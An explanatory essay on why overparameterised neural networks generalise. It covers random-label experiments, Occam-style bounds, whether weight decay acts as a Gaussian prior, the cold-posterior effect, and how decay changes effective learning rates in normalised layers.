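# Why Neural Networks Generalise: Weight Decay, Broad Basins, Simplicity Bias and Correlated Weights

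## What is there to explain about neural networks that generalise?

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Training sets these weights by gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. A network generalises when it also does well on examples it wasn't trained on. Modern networks usually do, even when they have far more weights than training examples and fit every one of those examples. Statisticians had long expected the opposite, since a model flexible enough to fit anything should fit the noise in its data along with the pattern. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman began a list of unanswered questions with "Why don't heavily parameterized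 neural networks overfit the data?" The Oxford physicists Mingard, Rees and colleagues found the list still surprisingly relevant 28 years later.

Many functions fit a network's training data, yet training arrives at one that also predicts well on new data. Four proposed explanations have drawn much of the attention. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each training step, may act like a prior belief that weights are small. Training may end in broad basins, which are regions of weight space where the loss stays low. Most settings of the weights may compute simple functions, so a search through weight space would tend to find those first. The weights within a trained layer may also be so correlated that the layer has fewer independent parts than its weight count suggests.

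### Two kinds of error

The training error of a classifier is the share of its n training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Experimenters can't check every possible example, so they estimate the true error with the test error, which is the share of mistakes on examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out these definitions for philosophers. They assume that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same source, so how a network performs on a different kind of data is a separate problem.

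A classifier can have a small gap between its training error and its error on new data and still be bad. One that guesses at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly on both sets. An interpolating network fits every training example, so its training error is zero and the gap equals its error on new data.

### The random-label experiments

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image-recognition networks on two versions of the same data, one with the true labels and one with every label replaced by a random one. They used the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings for both. Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%.

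The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). On the true labels, every network reached at least 99.8% training accuracy. The random-label runs used no weight decay.

| Network | Weights | Test, weight decay on | Test, weight decay off | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
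| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

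So the same network, trained the same way, has a gap of about 14 points on one set of labels and about 90 on the other. Fitting the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, and the networks also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a share of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. The networks were evidently learning whatever signal remained and also fitting the noise.

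The larger test was ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. The Inception V3 network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, with no retuning. On the true labels, the team switched three explicit regularisers on and off: weight decay, data augmentation, and dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training. Test accuracy was 77.84% with all three on, 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 67.18% with weight decay alone. With all three off, it was still 59.80%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Dropout and weight decay together did not prevent memorisation either, as the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. However, AlexNet failed to converge on random labels for CIFAR-10 when weight decay was on, so weight decay can restrict what at least one architecture fits.

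Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the error on new data. They also remarked that all the unregularised models generalise very well, which overstates how well the fully connected networks did. Those networks got about half the test images wrong, though random guessing would get nine in ten wrong. Mingard and colleagues distinguish the first-order question of why networks generalise at all, given that they could have memorised the training data, from the second-order question of how to gain further points of accuracy by tuning or augmentation. On ImageNet, the regularisers added 18 points of accuracy, and roughly 60 points came from other sources.

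### What the experiments ruled out

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test accuracy for a whole class of functions at once. The bound depends on the class's capacity, which is its ability to fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class fits random labels of +1 or −1 on the training inputs. It takes the function that best agrees with each random labelling and averages that agreement over many labellings. A class that can fit any random labelling scores about 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound is useless because it permits a gap of 100 percentage points, which no classifier can exceed.

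By 2016 theorists already knew that networks could express almost anything. Zhang and colleagues made this more precise by proving that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line and places one hidden unit's bend just before each example. Setting the output weights from left to right then fits each example without changing the network's output on earlier ones. For the CIFAR-10 training set, cropped as in these experiments, about 102,000 weights would suffice, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

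Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why random labels also rule out the remaining possibility, that gradient descent keeps a network's effective capacity low by reaching only a small part of what the network can express. If the reachable functions formed a small class, each one's training error would be close to its true error. No function can beat chance on random labels, so the training error would also have stayed near 90%, but it fell to zero.

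Uniform stability also fails to explain generalisation. It bounds the gap between training and test error by how much the trained model can change when one training example changes. This measure covers all possible labels, so any guarantee for the true labels would also apply to random labels, where the gap is very large.

The theorems are still true, but their conditions were not met. A guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires a low-capacity class, but a rich class may still do well on the sources people care about. The random-label result also does not rule out bounds that depend on which function training found. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such bounds had existed for decades and that understanding deep learning never required new foundations. He also points out that other models behave the same way. A polynomial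 of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly.

### Why fitting the data cannot be enough

Training data alone determine little about what a function returns on other inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another number from the same range. Suppose an unknown function returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. It could still return any of the 19 numbers at 0.

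The three observations fix three of the 19 outputs and leave 16 free, with 19 choices for each. So 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations perfectly. For the unseen input 0, exactly 19^15 of these functions return 0, 19^15 return 1, and so on up to 18. The same split holds for every other unseen input, so a learner that treats all fitting functions alike has learned nothing about the outputs it hasn't seen.

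Most people would guess the identity, f₁(x) = x. The function f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the remainder taken on division by 19, fits just as well and returns 9 at 0. Capacity gives no reason to prefer the identity, even though f₂ looks contrived. The identity belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members, and f₂ belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361. Both classes are small enough for the same guarantee about the gap to hold. If the true function is f₁ or f₂, the class that contains it does well and the other does badly.

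Past experience does not break the tie either, so something outside the data has to. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier problem as one observation of a larger function that maps problems to solutions, and the same counting argument applies to that function.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. In explicit regularisation, the engineer adds this preference on purpose, for example by penalising large weights. In implicit regularisation, it comes from the architecture, the initialisation or the optimiser, with no penalty in the loss. Zhang and colleagues work through an example of the implicit kind, in which gradient descent trains a linear model with more weights than examples, starting with all weights at zero. Every update adds multiples of training examples to the weights, so the weights always remain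 a weighted sum of the examples. Only one solution that fits the training data exactly has that form, and it is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent therefore finds it without any penalty on large weights.

### From weights to functions

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, but how well the network generalises depends on the function those weights compute. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term parameter-function map for the map from each setting w of the weights to the input-output function f that the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes w but not f. Some functions may therefore occupy much more of weight space than others.

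Bayes' rule turns such differences into predictions. For weights w and training data S it reads

p(w | S) = p(S | w) p(w) / p(S).

Here the prior p(w) is a density over weights, chosen before seeing the data. The likelihood p(S | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed labels. The denominator p(S) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it is the same for every w. The result, p(w | S), is the posterior.

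A single network can be chosen from a posterior in two ways, which can give very different results. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. A posterior sample is a random draw, which lands in each region with probability equal to that region's share of the total. For example, the posterior for a single weight might have a spike of height 10 and width 0.01, and elsewhere a plateau of height 0.9 and width 1. The MAP estimate is in the spike, but the spike contains only a tenth of the probability, so nine samples in ten come from the plateau. Minimising a loss plus a penalty amounts to searching for a MAP estimate, whereas arguments about a basin's volume apply to posterior samples.

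The same rule works for functions. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with weights drawn at random from p(w) computes the function f. If the data only rule out the functions that don't fit them, the posterior probability of a fitting function is P(f) divided by the total prior probability of all fitting functions. With a uniform prior over functions on the 19 numbers, each possible output at 0 still has a probability of 1/19, so the data provide no information about that output.

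A slightly uneven prior changes this quickly, but only if it favours the true function. Suppose the prior puts one millionth of its weight on the identity and spreads the rest evenly. Each observation that agrees with the identity eliminates 18 out of every 19 of the other functions that remain. The identity's posterior probability is still below 1% after three such observations, but it is about 71% after five and about 98% after six. If the truth were f₂ instead, any fourth observation would rule out the identity, and predictions would fall back to chance.

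### The Occam bound

A prior over functions also gives a guarantee that survives the random-label experiments. Suppose P assigns probabilities to a countable list of functions, and someone fixes P before seeing the n training examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, every function f on the list satisfies

gap(f) ≤ √( (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ).

Wilson gives a short proof. For a function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t to at most exp(−2nt²). Each function f gets its own margin t, chosen so that this bound equals δP(f). Solving for t gives the right-hand side above. The chances of failure add up to at most δ, because the prior probabilities add up to at most 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no function on the list exceeds its margin, including the one training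 selects.

Take P(f) = 2^−100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then ln 1/P(f) is about 69.3 and ln 1/δ is about 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is about 0.0036, and the square root of that is about 0.06. With 95% confidence, a function with this prior probability therefore has a gap of at most about six percentage points. The formula does not depend on the size of the list, so a network that can express every labelling can still have a small bound, provided the function it learns had a high enough prior probability.

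Random labels break the bound, as they should. There are 10^10,000 ways to label 10,000 images with ten classes, and they have to share a total prior probability of 1. The functions that fit a typical random labelling therefore have a prior probability of about 10^−10,000 at most, and the bound comes out above 1 whatever prior one chose. Zhang and colleagues asked, in a 2021 update of their paper, that any proposed measure of generalisation come out differently on natural and on randomised data, and Wilson rightly observes that this one does. The numbers can be informative for real networks as well. He cites a 2022 result of Lotfi and colleagues, who guaranteed with at least 95% probability that a model with millions of weights errs on no more than 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. (A relative of the bound covers Gaussian distributions over weights.)

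The bound does not determine the prior P. It holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours f₂ over the identity, but a badly chosen prior makes it loose. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the standard capacity measures also do not distinguish between such preferences; for example, flipping the outputs of every function in a class on any fixed set of inputs does not change the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that a tight Occam-style bound for a real network rests partly on the assumption that functions with high prior probability can fit the data.

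### Four tests for an explanation

Each proposed explanation attributes low error on new data to some property, such as small weights or a broad basin. If the explanation is right, that property should vary with generalisation across networks. The preference for small weights has trouble meeting this test even in linear models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues fitted the training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6%, but the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to about 390. The norm was therefore a poor predictor of generalisation here, although the comparison is rough because the two norms belong to different input features.

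A property may correlate reliably with generalisation only because both have a common cause, so it also matters whether changing the property changes generalisation. This is easy to test for weight decay, and the effect depends on the setting. Weight decay changed test accuracy by less than two percentage points in all of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons, but by more than seven on ImageNet when no other regulariser was on. It is harder to change the breadth of a basin or the correlations between weights without changing something else.

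If networks still generalise without a property, that property cannot be the whole answer to the first-order question. This rules out weight decay as the whole answer, since the networks in the table did almost as well without it. But this kind of evidence does not prove that the removed property had no effect, because a network may have other sources of the same preference.

Last, an explanation should give a reason why the preferred functions suit real data, which is the requirement that proposals most often fail to meet. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that researchers find a preference for smooth, small-norm or compressible functions and call it simplicity, without arguing that such functions predict well. They consider whether the world itself may be simple, but doubt that such a general claim explains much. They also consider that people may collect and organise data in ways that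 leave simple patterns in them, or that the reason may differ between domains. Ebtekar and colleagues instead offer a theorem on universal induction that compares a learner with the rivals actually available to it and guarantees nothing about the world.

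## Is weight decay a Gaussian prior over the weights?

People often interpret weight decay as a Gaussian prior, which assumes that each weight comes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The algebra behind this interpretation is correct for plain gradient descent, but it concerns only the single best setting of the weights. It also fails for the form of weight decay that most large networks now use.

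### From the prior to the penalty

Suppose each weight independently has the prior N(0, σ²), a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

−ln p(w | S) = −ln p(S | w) − ln p(w) + ln p(S).

The last term does not depend on w, so it has no effect on where the minimum lies. The prior density of a single weight is proportional to exp(−wᵢ²/2σ²). Multiplying these densities together and taking the negative logarithm gives

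−ln p(w) = ‖w‖²/2σ² + constant,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the N training examples are independent, the likelihood is a product too, and its negative logarithm is the sum of the losses ℓᵢ(w) on the individual examples. (This assumes a loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.) The posterior density is therefore highest where Σ ℓᵢ(w) + ‖w‖²/2σ² is lowest. Engineers usually minimise the mean loss, and dividing by N leaves the minimum in the same place:

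(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(w) + ‖w‖²/(2Nσ²).

A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the mean loss matches a zero-mean Gaussian prior with variance σ² on each weight when λ = 1/(Nσ²), where N is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.0005, both typical for image classifiers, σ² is 1/25 and σ is 0.2. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Krogh and Hertz (1991) with formalising the penalty for neural networks and MacKay (1992) with the Bayesian framework behind it.

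One problem is that the implied σ depends on N, although a belief held before seeing the data should not depend on how much data there is. If an engineer doubles the training set and leaves λ alone, σ falls from 0.2 to about 0.14. N is also easy to leave out. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) gives the prior variance as 1/λ even though the loss is averaged over N examples, which would make σ about 45 in the example above.

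### The minimum is not a typical sample

The MAP estimate is the minimum of the penalised loss, where the gradient of the loss cancels the gradient of the penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to infer hidden penalties from trained weights. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its loss gradient is zero, so its penalty gradient must also be zero, which puts the weight at exactly zero. In a sample from the posterior, the same weight is a random draw from the prior, typically about 0.2 in size.

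Over millions of weights this difference becomes enormous. If a network's ten million weights are drawn from N(0, 0.2²), their norm ‖w‖ is about 0.2 × √10,000,000 ≈ 632, and more than 99% of such networks have a norm between 632 and 633. The prior density is e^5,000,000 times as high at zero as at a typical network, but the region near zero has so little volume that practically no networks land there. So the prior's mass lies in a thin shell far from its peak. The penalty falls with every reduction in the norm, whereas someone who held this prior would be almost certain that the norm was about 632. Ordinary training also starts far from the shell, because standard initialisation gives the weights of a layer with 900 inputs a standard deviation of about 0.03, and ten million such weights have a norm of roughly 100.

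The data could pull the posterior away from the shell, but they seem to do so only a little. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the posteriors of an image network and a text network. Most weights varied across samples about as much as they do under the prior. The average square of such a weight is at least about σ², so typical samples have norms about as large as those of draws from the prior.

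Izmailov and colleagues also report that these samples have a higher training loss than the solutions found by SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples). On MNIST, both did about equally well on clean test images. With heavy noise added to the images, the SGD network still got nearly 60% right, while a single posterior sample got about 20%.

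An argument that small weights produce simple functions therefore supports the penalty but not the prior. Musat relates the smallest norm that can compute a function to the length of the shortest program for it, but finds no easy way to extend this to random weights. As his networks grow, independently drawn weights almost never have a small norm, unless nearly all the networks produce no output.

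### What depends on the choice of coordinates

A MAP estimate also depends on how the weights are parameterised. Suppose a positive weight w has posterior density w·e^(−w), which peaks at w = 1. Using log w instead multiplies the density by w, because a small step in log w covers a range of w proportional to w, and the peak moves to w = 2. Posterior samples do not change, because every range of weights keeps the same probability. For example, half of the probability lies below w ≈ 1.68 under either parameterisation.

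An engineer could replace one weight w in a network with a product uv of two weights without changing the functions the network can compute. For a given w, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is 2|w|, so decay on u and v acts as a penalty of λ|w|, whereas decay on w itself gives (λ/2)w². A penalty on the absolute value corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

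Normalisation layers cause a more serious problem. Such a layer subtracts the mean from each unit's input and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling all the weights feeding a unit doubles both the input's distance from its mean and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the weights are nearly zero.) The function therefore depends on the direction of the weight vector but not its length, so a penalty on the length does not rule out any function. The penalised loss also has no minimum here, because shrinking these weights always lowers it further.

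The Gaussian still makes sense as a distribution over these weights, but σ doesn't affect which functions a random network tends to compute, because every direction is equally likely whatever σ is. Decay can still affect training, because shorter weight vectors turn further at each step, which amounts to a higher learning rate. *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) points out that this account covers only layers followed by normalisation, and argues that the Gaussian prior cannot explain the success of weight decay either. A network's last layer usually has no normalisation after it, so the penalty does restrict the function there.

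### Decay outside the loss

For SGD, adding a penalty to the loss and shrinking the weights directly are the same thing. With learning rate α and mean loss L, one step on the penalised loss is

w ← w − α(∇L + λw) = (1 − αλ)w − α∇L.

With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step shrinks every weight by 0.005%. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) point out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that if an engineer fixes the shrinkage per step, the equivalent λ is that fraction divided by α, so changing the learning rate changes the implied prior.

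The equivalence fails for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient m by a running estimate s of that gradient's typical size. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well. Take two weights of equal value whose gradients typically have sizes 0.01 and 1. Adam then shrinks the first about 100 times as fast as the second. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW, which takes the decay out of the loss and applies it directly. In the form that the software library PyTorch uses, which *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) writes out, the step is

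w ← (1 − αλ)w − α m/s.

Now both weights shrink at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no penalty of the form (λ′/2)‖w‖² reproduces these steps unless s is the same for every weight. If s differed between weights but stayed fixed over time, AdamW would be minimising the loss plus (λ/2) Σ sᵢwᵢ². Matching this penalty to a Gaussian as before gives each weight its own prior variance, 1/(Nλsᵢ), so the first weight in the example would have a prior ten times as wide as the second. But s is computed from gradients on the training data, so a Gaussian with these widths cannot be a belief held before seeing the data. Adam also updates s at every step, so there is no fixed penalty and therefore no fixed prior.

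Musat says that decoupled weight decay breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation, but *Direct Message Approximation* still describes AdamW as the closest gradient-based analogue of MAP estimation with a Gaussian prior.

A different Bayesian derivation does produce decoupled decay. *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (Aitchison, 2018) treats training as tracking a moving target. The best value for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, so it drifts as they train. Before each step, the optimiser predicts the target's new value. Aitchison models the drift as a small random move combined with a slight pull towards zero, so the prediction is the old estimate times a factor just below 1. The optimiser then corrects the prediction using the next gradient as a noisy observation of the target, with larger corrections for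 weights whose target is more uncertain. The shrinkage happens in the prediction step, separately from the rescaling of the gradient in the correction step, as in AdamW.

This derivation also contains a Gaussian, which is the distribution the target would settle into if it drifted without any data. With Aitchison's typical values, a step scale η of 0.001 and a variance σ² of 0.001, the predicted shrinkage η²/(2σ²) is 0.05% per step. He then replaces this expression with a free parameter to match common practice, so the theory explains where the decay enters but does not fix its strength. It also does not determine which functions are plausible, since its assumptions concern how the optimum moves during training.

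Another theory of Adam, not based on Bayesian inference, leads to the opposite recommendation. *FAdam* (2024) interprets Adam as a natural-gradient method, which measures steps by how much they change the network's predicted probabilities. It keeps decay out of the loss, because the loss should be only a log-likelihood, but recommends rescaling the decay in the same way as the gradient, which AdamW does not do.

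### Cold posteriors

Even where the equivalence holds, it justifies the penalty only if the Gaussian is a reasonable prior. One test is to sample from the posterior and see how well the samples predict. Researchers usually average the predictions of many samples, and they vary a temperature T:

p_T(w | S) ∝ [p(S | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate it around its peaks, and as T approaches zero all of its mass moves to the MAP estimate. If the prior and the likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average.

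In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled weights with noisy gradient steps on small batches, using the ResNet-20 image network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB film reviews. At temperature T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Lowering the temperature improved them, which is called the cold-posterior effect. The image network improved considerably below T = 0.1 and still beat SGD at T = 0.0001, while the text network did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

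Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, among other possible causes. When they drew random weights for the ResNet from N(0, 1), each resulting network put most of the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. This effect persisted when they changed the prior's variance, and it was stronger in larger networks. To check the sampler, they generated artificial data from the prior, which meant T = 1 had to be best, and they confirmed this on small networks. They still called the evidence against the prior inconclusive.

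We cannot infer the right temperature from weight decay, because raising the whole posterior to a power does not move its peak. On 50,000 images, a coefficient of 0.0005 is equally consistent with σ = 0.2 if each image is counted once and σ = 0.02 if each is counted 100 times. These are very different beliefs, but the penalised loss has the same minimum under both.

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the test with far more accurate sampling. They computed every gradient on the full training set, using 512 of Google's TPU chips, and their CIFAR-10 experiment took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, predictions averaged over the samples reached 89.64% test accuracy, compared with 83.44% for a single SGD network and 88.49% for an ensemble of 50 (each figure is a mean over three independent runs). On IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they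 tried. The advantage did not hold on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the averaged samples scored 70.91%, against 71.04% for SGD and 76.99% for the ensemble.

### The dispute over data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues had used data augmentation on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues had not, and they attributed the disagreement largely to this difference. They reran the Wenzel team's code with and without random flips and crops. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for two kinds of normalisation layer, one of which, filter response normalisation, processes each image separately.

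| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46 | 91.12 |
| Batch | No | 86.93 | 85.20 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47 | 89.63 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27 | 80.84 |

Cooling helped when the data were augmented and hurt when they were not. One explanation is that augmented copies are extra data, so the posterior should be sharper. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) object that nobody labels the copies separately, so their labels are not independent evidence. An image also has infinitely many rotations, and counting each as a new example would leave the prior with no influence. They instead averaged the network's output over the copies of an image and computed one likelihood from the average. The cold-posterior effect persisted, so an invalid likelihood cannot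 be its only cause.

*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) defends cooling differently. It proves that, once the model includes the correlations between augmented copies, a tempered posterior approximates the correct one. On this account, cooling helps because of how the experimenters counted their data, so its benefit is not evidence against the Gaussian prior.

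Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, argue that augmentation is sufficient but not necessary for the cold posterior effect, citing the IMDB result, which used no augmentation. That example is shaky, because Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% at T = 1, compared with the 81% reported in the original paper. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) argues that the effect nearly disappears without augmentation in all of the original examples.

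But Noci and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not rely on IMDB. The log-likelihood is a sum over all the training examples, whereas the log-prior enters only once, so the prior counts for more when there are fewer examples. If a bad prior causes the effect, the effect should get stronger when they train on smaller random subsets. They report that this experiment strongly linked the effect to the prior. They also produced the effect by keeping only images on which several simulated labellers agreed, and concluded that the effect probably has no single cause.

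Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) raise a related problem in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They argue that common priors greatly overestimate the label noise in clean benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. Most people would expect to learn little from relabelling the training images, and a cooler posterior can reflect that belief better. Their objection is to the functions the prior favours, so changing the width of the Gaussian may not answer it.

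### Does another prior do better?

Izmailov and colleagues compared three priors on IMDB. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians, and 86.9% with a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. Changing the Gaussian's width over a wide range had little effect, although very narrow priors hurt performance. Normalisation would explain some of this insensitivity in the image network, but the text network was also fairly insensitive. They concluded that the prior over functions depends far more on the architecture than on the distribution of the weights.

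Newer work has not settled whether the Gaussian prior causes the cold-posterior effect. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the effect with a Gaussian prior in Q-learning, where an agent learns from rewards to estimate the value of its actions. On simplified Atari games, agents played better at lower temperatures across 50 random seeds.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on three image datasets, using seven approximate methods, temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, and no augmentation. Within each method, the curves for the four priors mostly overlapped, although their tails differ greatly. The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of prior. Methods that approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight showed a strong cold-posterior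 effect and had the lowest accuracy. Methods that train a set of networks and push them apart showed a weaker effect and often matched or beat SGD with weight decay.

So the approximation alone can make cooling look useful. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Odgers and others that independent-Gaussian approximations can overestimate the variance of a network's predictions, an error that cooling partly corrects. In their own comparison, Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's settings fixed and left out priors designed for a particular architecture, such as those with correlated weights.

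## How does weight decay improve trained networks?

Weight decay could improve a network by restricting which function it learns. A Gaussian prior would do this by making functions that need large weights less plausible. Decay could also change how the optimisation runs, for example by altering how far each step moves the network. Test accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two explanations, because a different training path can also end at a different function. A more informative test is to remove decay and adjust the learning rate to compensate. If decay only changes the optimisation, this should produce an equally good network.

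### The effective learning rate

In layers followed by normalisation, weight decay does not limit which functions the network can compute, so it can only act by changing how the network trains. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) explains how.

Let w be a weight vector in such a layer. The gradient is at right angles to w, because changing the length of w doesn't change the loss. It is also inversely proportional to the length of w, because a step of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Let g be the size of the gradient when w has length 1. A step of plain SGD with learning rate α moves the weights sideways by αg/‖w‖, and dividing this by the length of w gives the angle in radians:

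turn ≈ αg/‖w‖².

Van Laarhoven calls α/‖w‖² the effective learning rate. Halving the weights quadruples it. (Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is α/‖w‖.)

Each sideways step also lengthens the vector. By Pythagoras, ‖w‖² grows by (αg/‖w‖)². Without decay nothing shortens the vector again, so the turns keep getting smaller. Decay removes about 2αλ‖w‖² from the squared length at each step, and the two effects balance when

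2αλ‖w‖² = α²g²/‖w‖².

At that point the turn is √(2αλ) radians per step, whatever the size of the gradient or the initial weights. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 it is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the equilibrium rate as √(α/λ), but its own formula for the norm gives √(αλ).)

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the analysis to other optimisers, using a simplified model in which noise dominates the gradient. They predict that under AdamW, all neurons in normalised layers turn at the same average rate. When the penalty is added to Adam's loss instead, the rate depends on the size of each neuron's gradients, so some neurons turn much faster than others. Their experiments suggest that this difference explains part of AdamW's advantage. Networks can take a while to reach equilibrium. With a learning rate of 0.0006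 and a decay of 0.1, their formula implies that the squared norm needs about 8,300 steps to close 63% of its distance from equilibrium.

### Replacing decay with something else

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran the substitution test on image classifiers. Decay raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet32 trained with SGD from 85.47% to 86.63% without batch normalisation, and from 86.13% to 90.65% with it. So decay helped this network more when batch normalisation prevented it from restricting most of the layers. For another network, VGG16, the gain was just under two points with or without normalisation. On CIFAR-100, decaying only the unnormalised last layer made no apparent difference, while decaying the other layers gave most of the benefit.

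They then trained a ResNet32 without weight decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled every normalised layer to the norm it had at the same stage of a run with decay. This rescaling affects only how much later steps change the direction of the weights. It removed almost the entire accuracy gap between training with and without decay, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest.

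This result does not cover every optimiser. Decay raised the accuracy of VGG16 without normalisation from 83.85% to 89.81% under a version of K-FAC, an optimiser that uses information about the curvature of the loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that in a linear network, decay under this optimiser restricts the function by penalising how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the input.

For the more common optimisers, later work has replaced decay with direct control of how far each update turns the weights. Kosson and colleagues got the benefits of decay this way and needed much less warm-up, the initial period in which engineers gradually raise the learning rate. *Muown Implicitly Performs Angular Step-size Decay* (2026) describes another optimiser in which an explicit angular step size makes decay unnecessary. Hyperball, described in *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), keeps the norms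 of weight matrices and updates fixed. On language models with up to 1.2 billion weights, its advantage over decay was equivalent to 20–30% of the training tokens (the word pieces that such models read). *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) cautions that the simple formula for the turn holds only when updates are at right angles to the weights. Otherwise the turn also depends on the angle between the update and the weights.

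### Why image networks benefit from continued noise

The effective learning rate describes how decay affects training, but it doesn't explain why the resulting network predicts better. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for image classifiers. In its experiments, ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with different initial learning rates, and the rate was then lowered to 0.001 in every run. Several runs ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. Only the runs that started with a large learning rate reached the best test error. The MAP estimate depends only on the penalised loss, so the prior cannot explain this difference.

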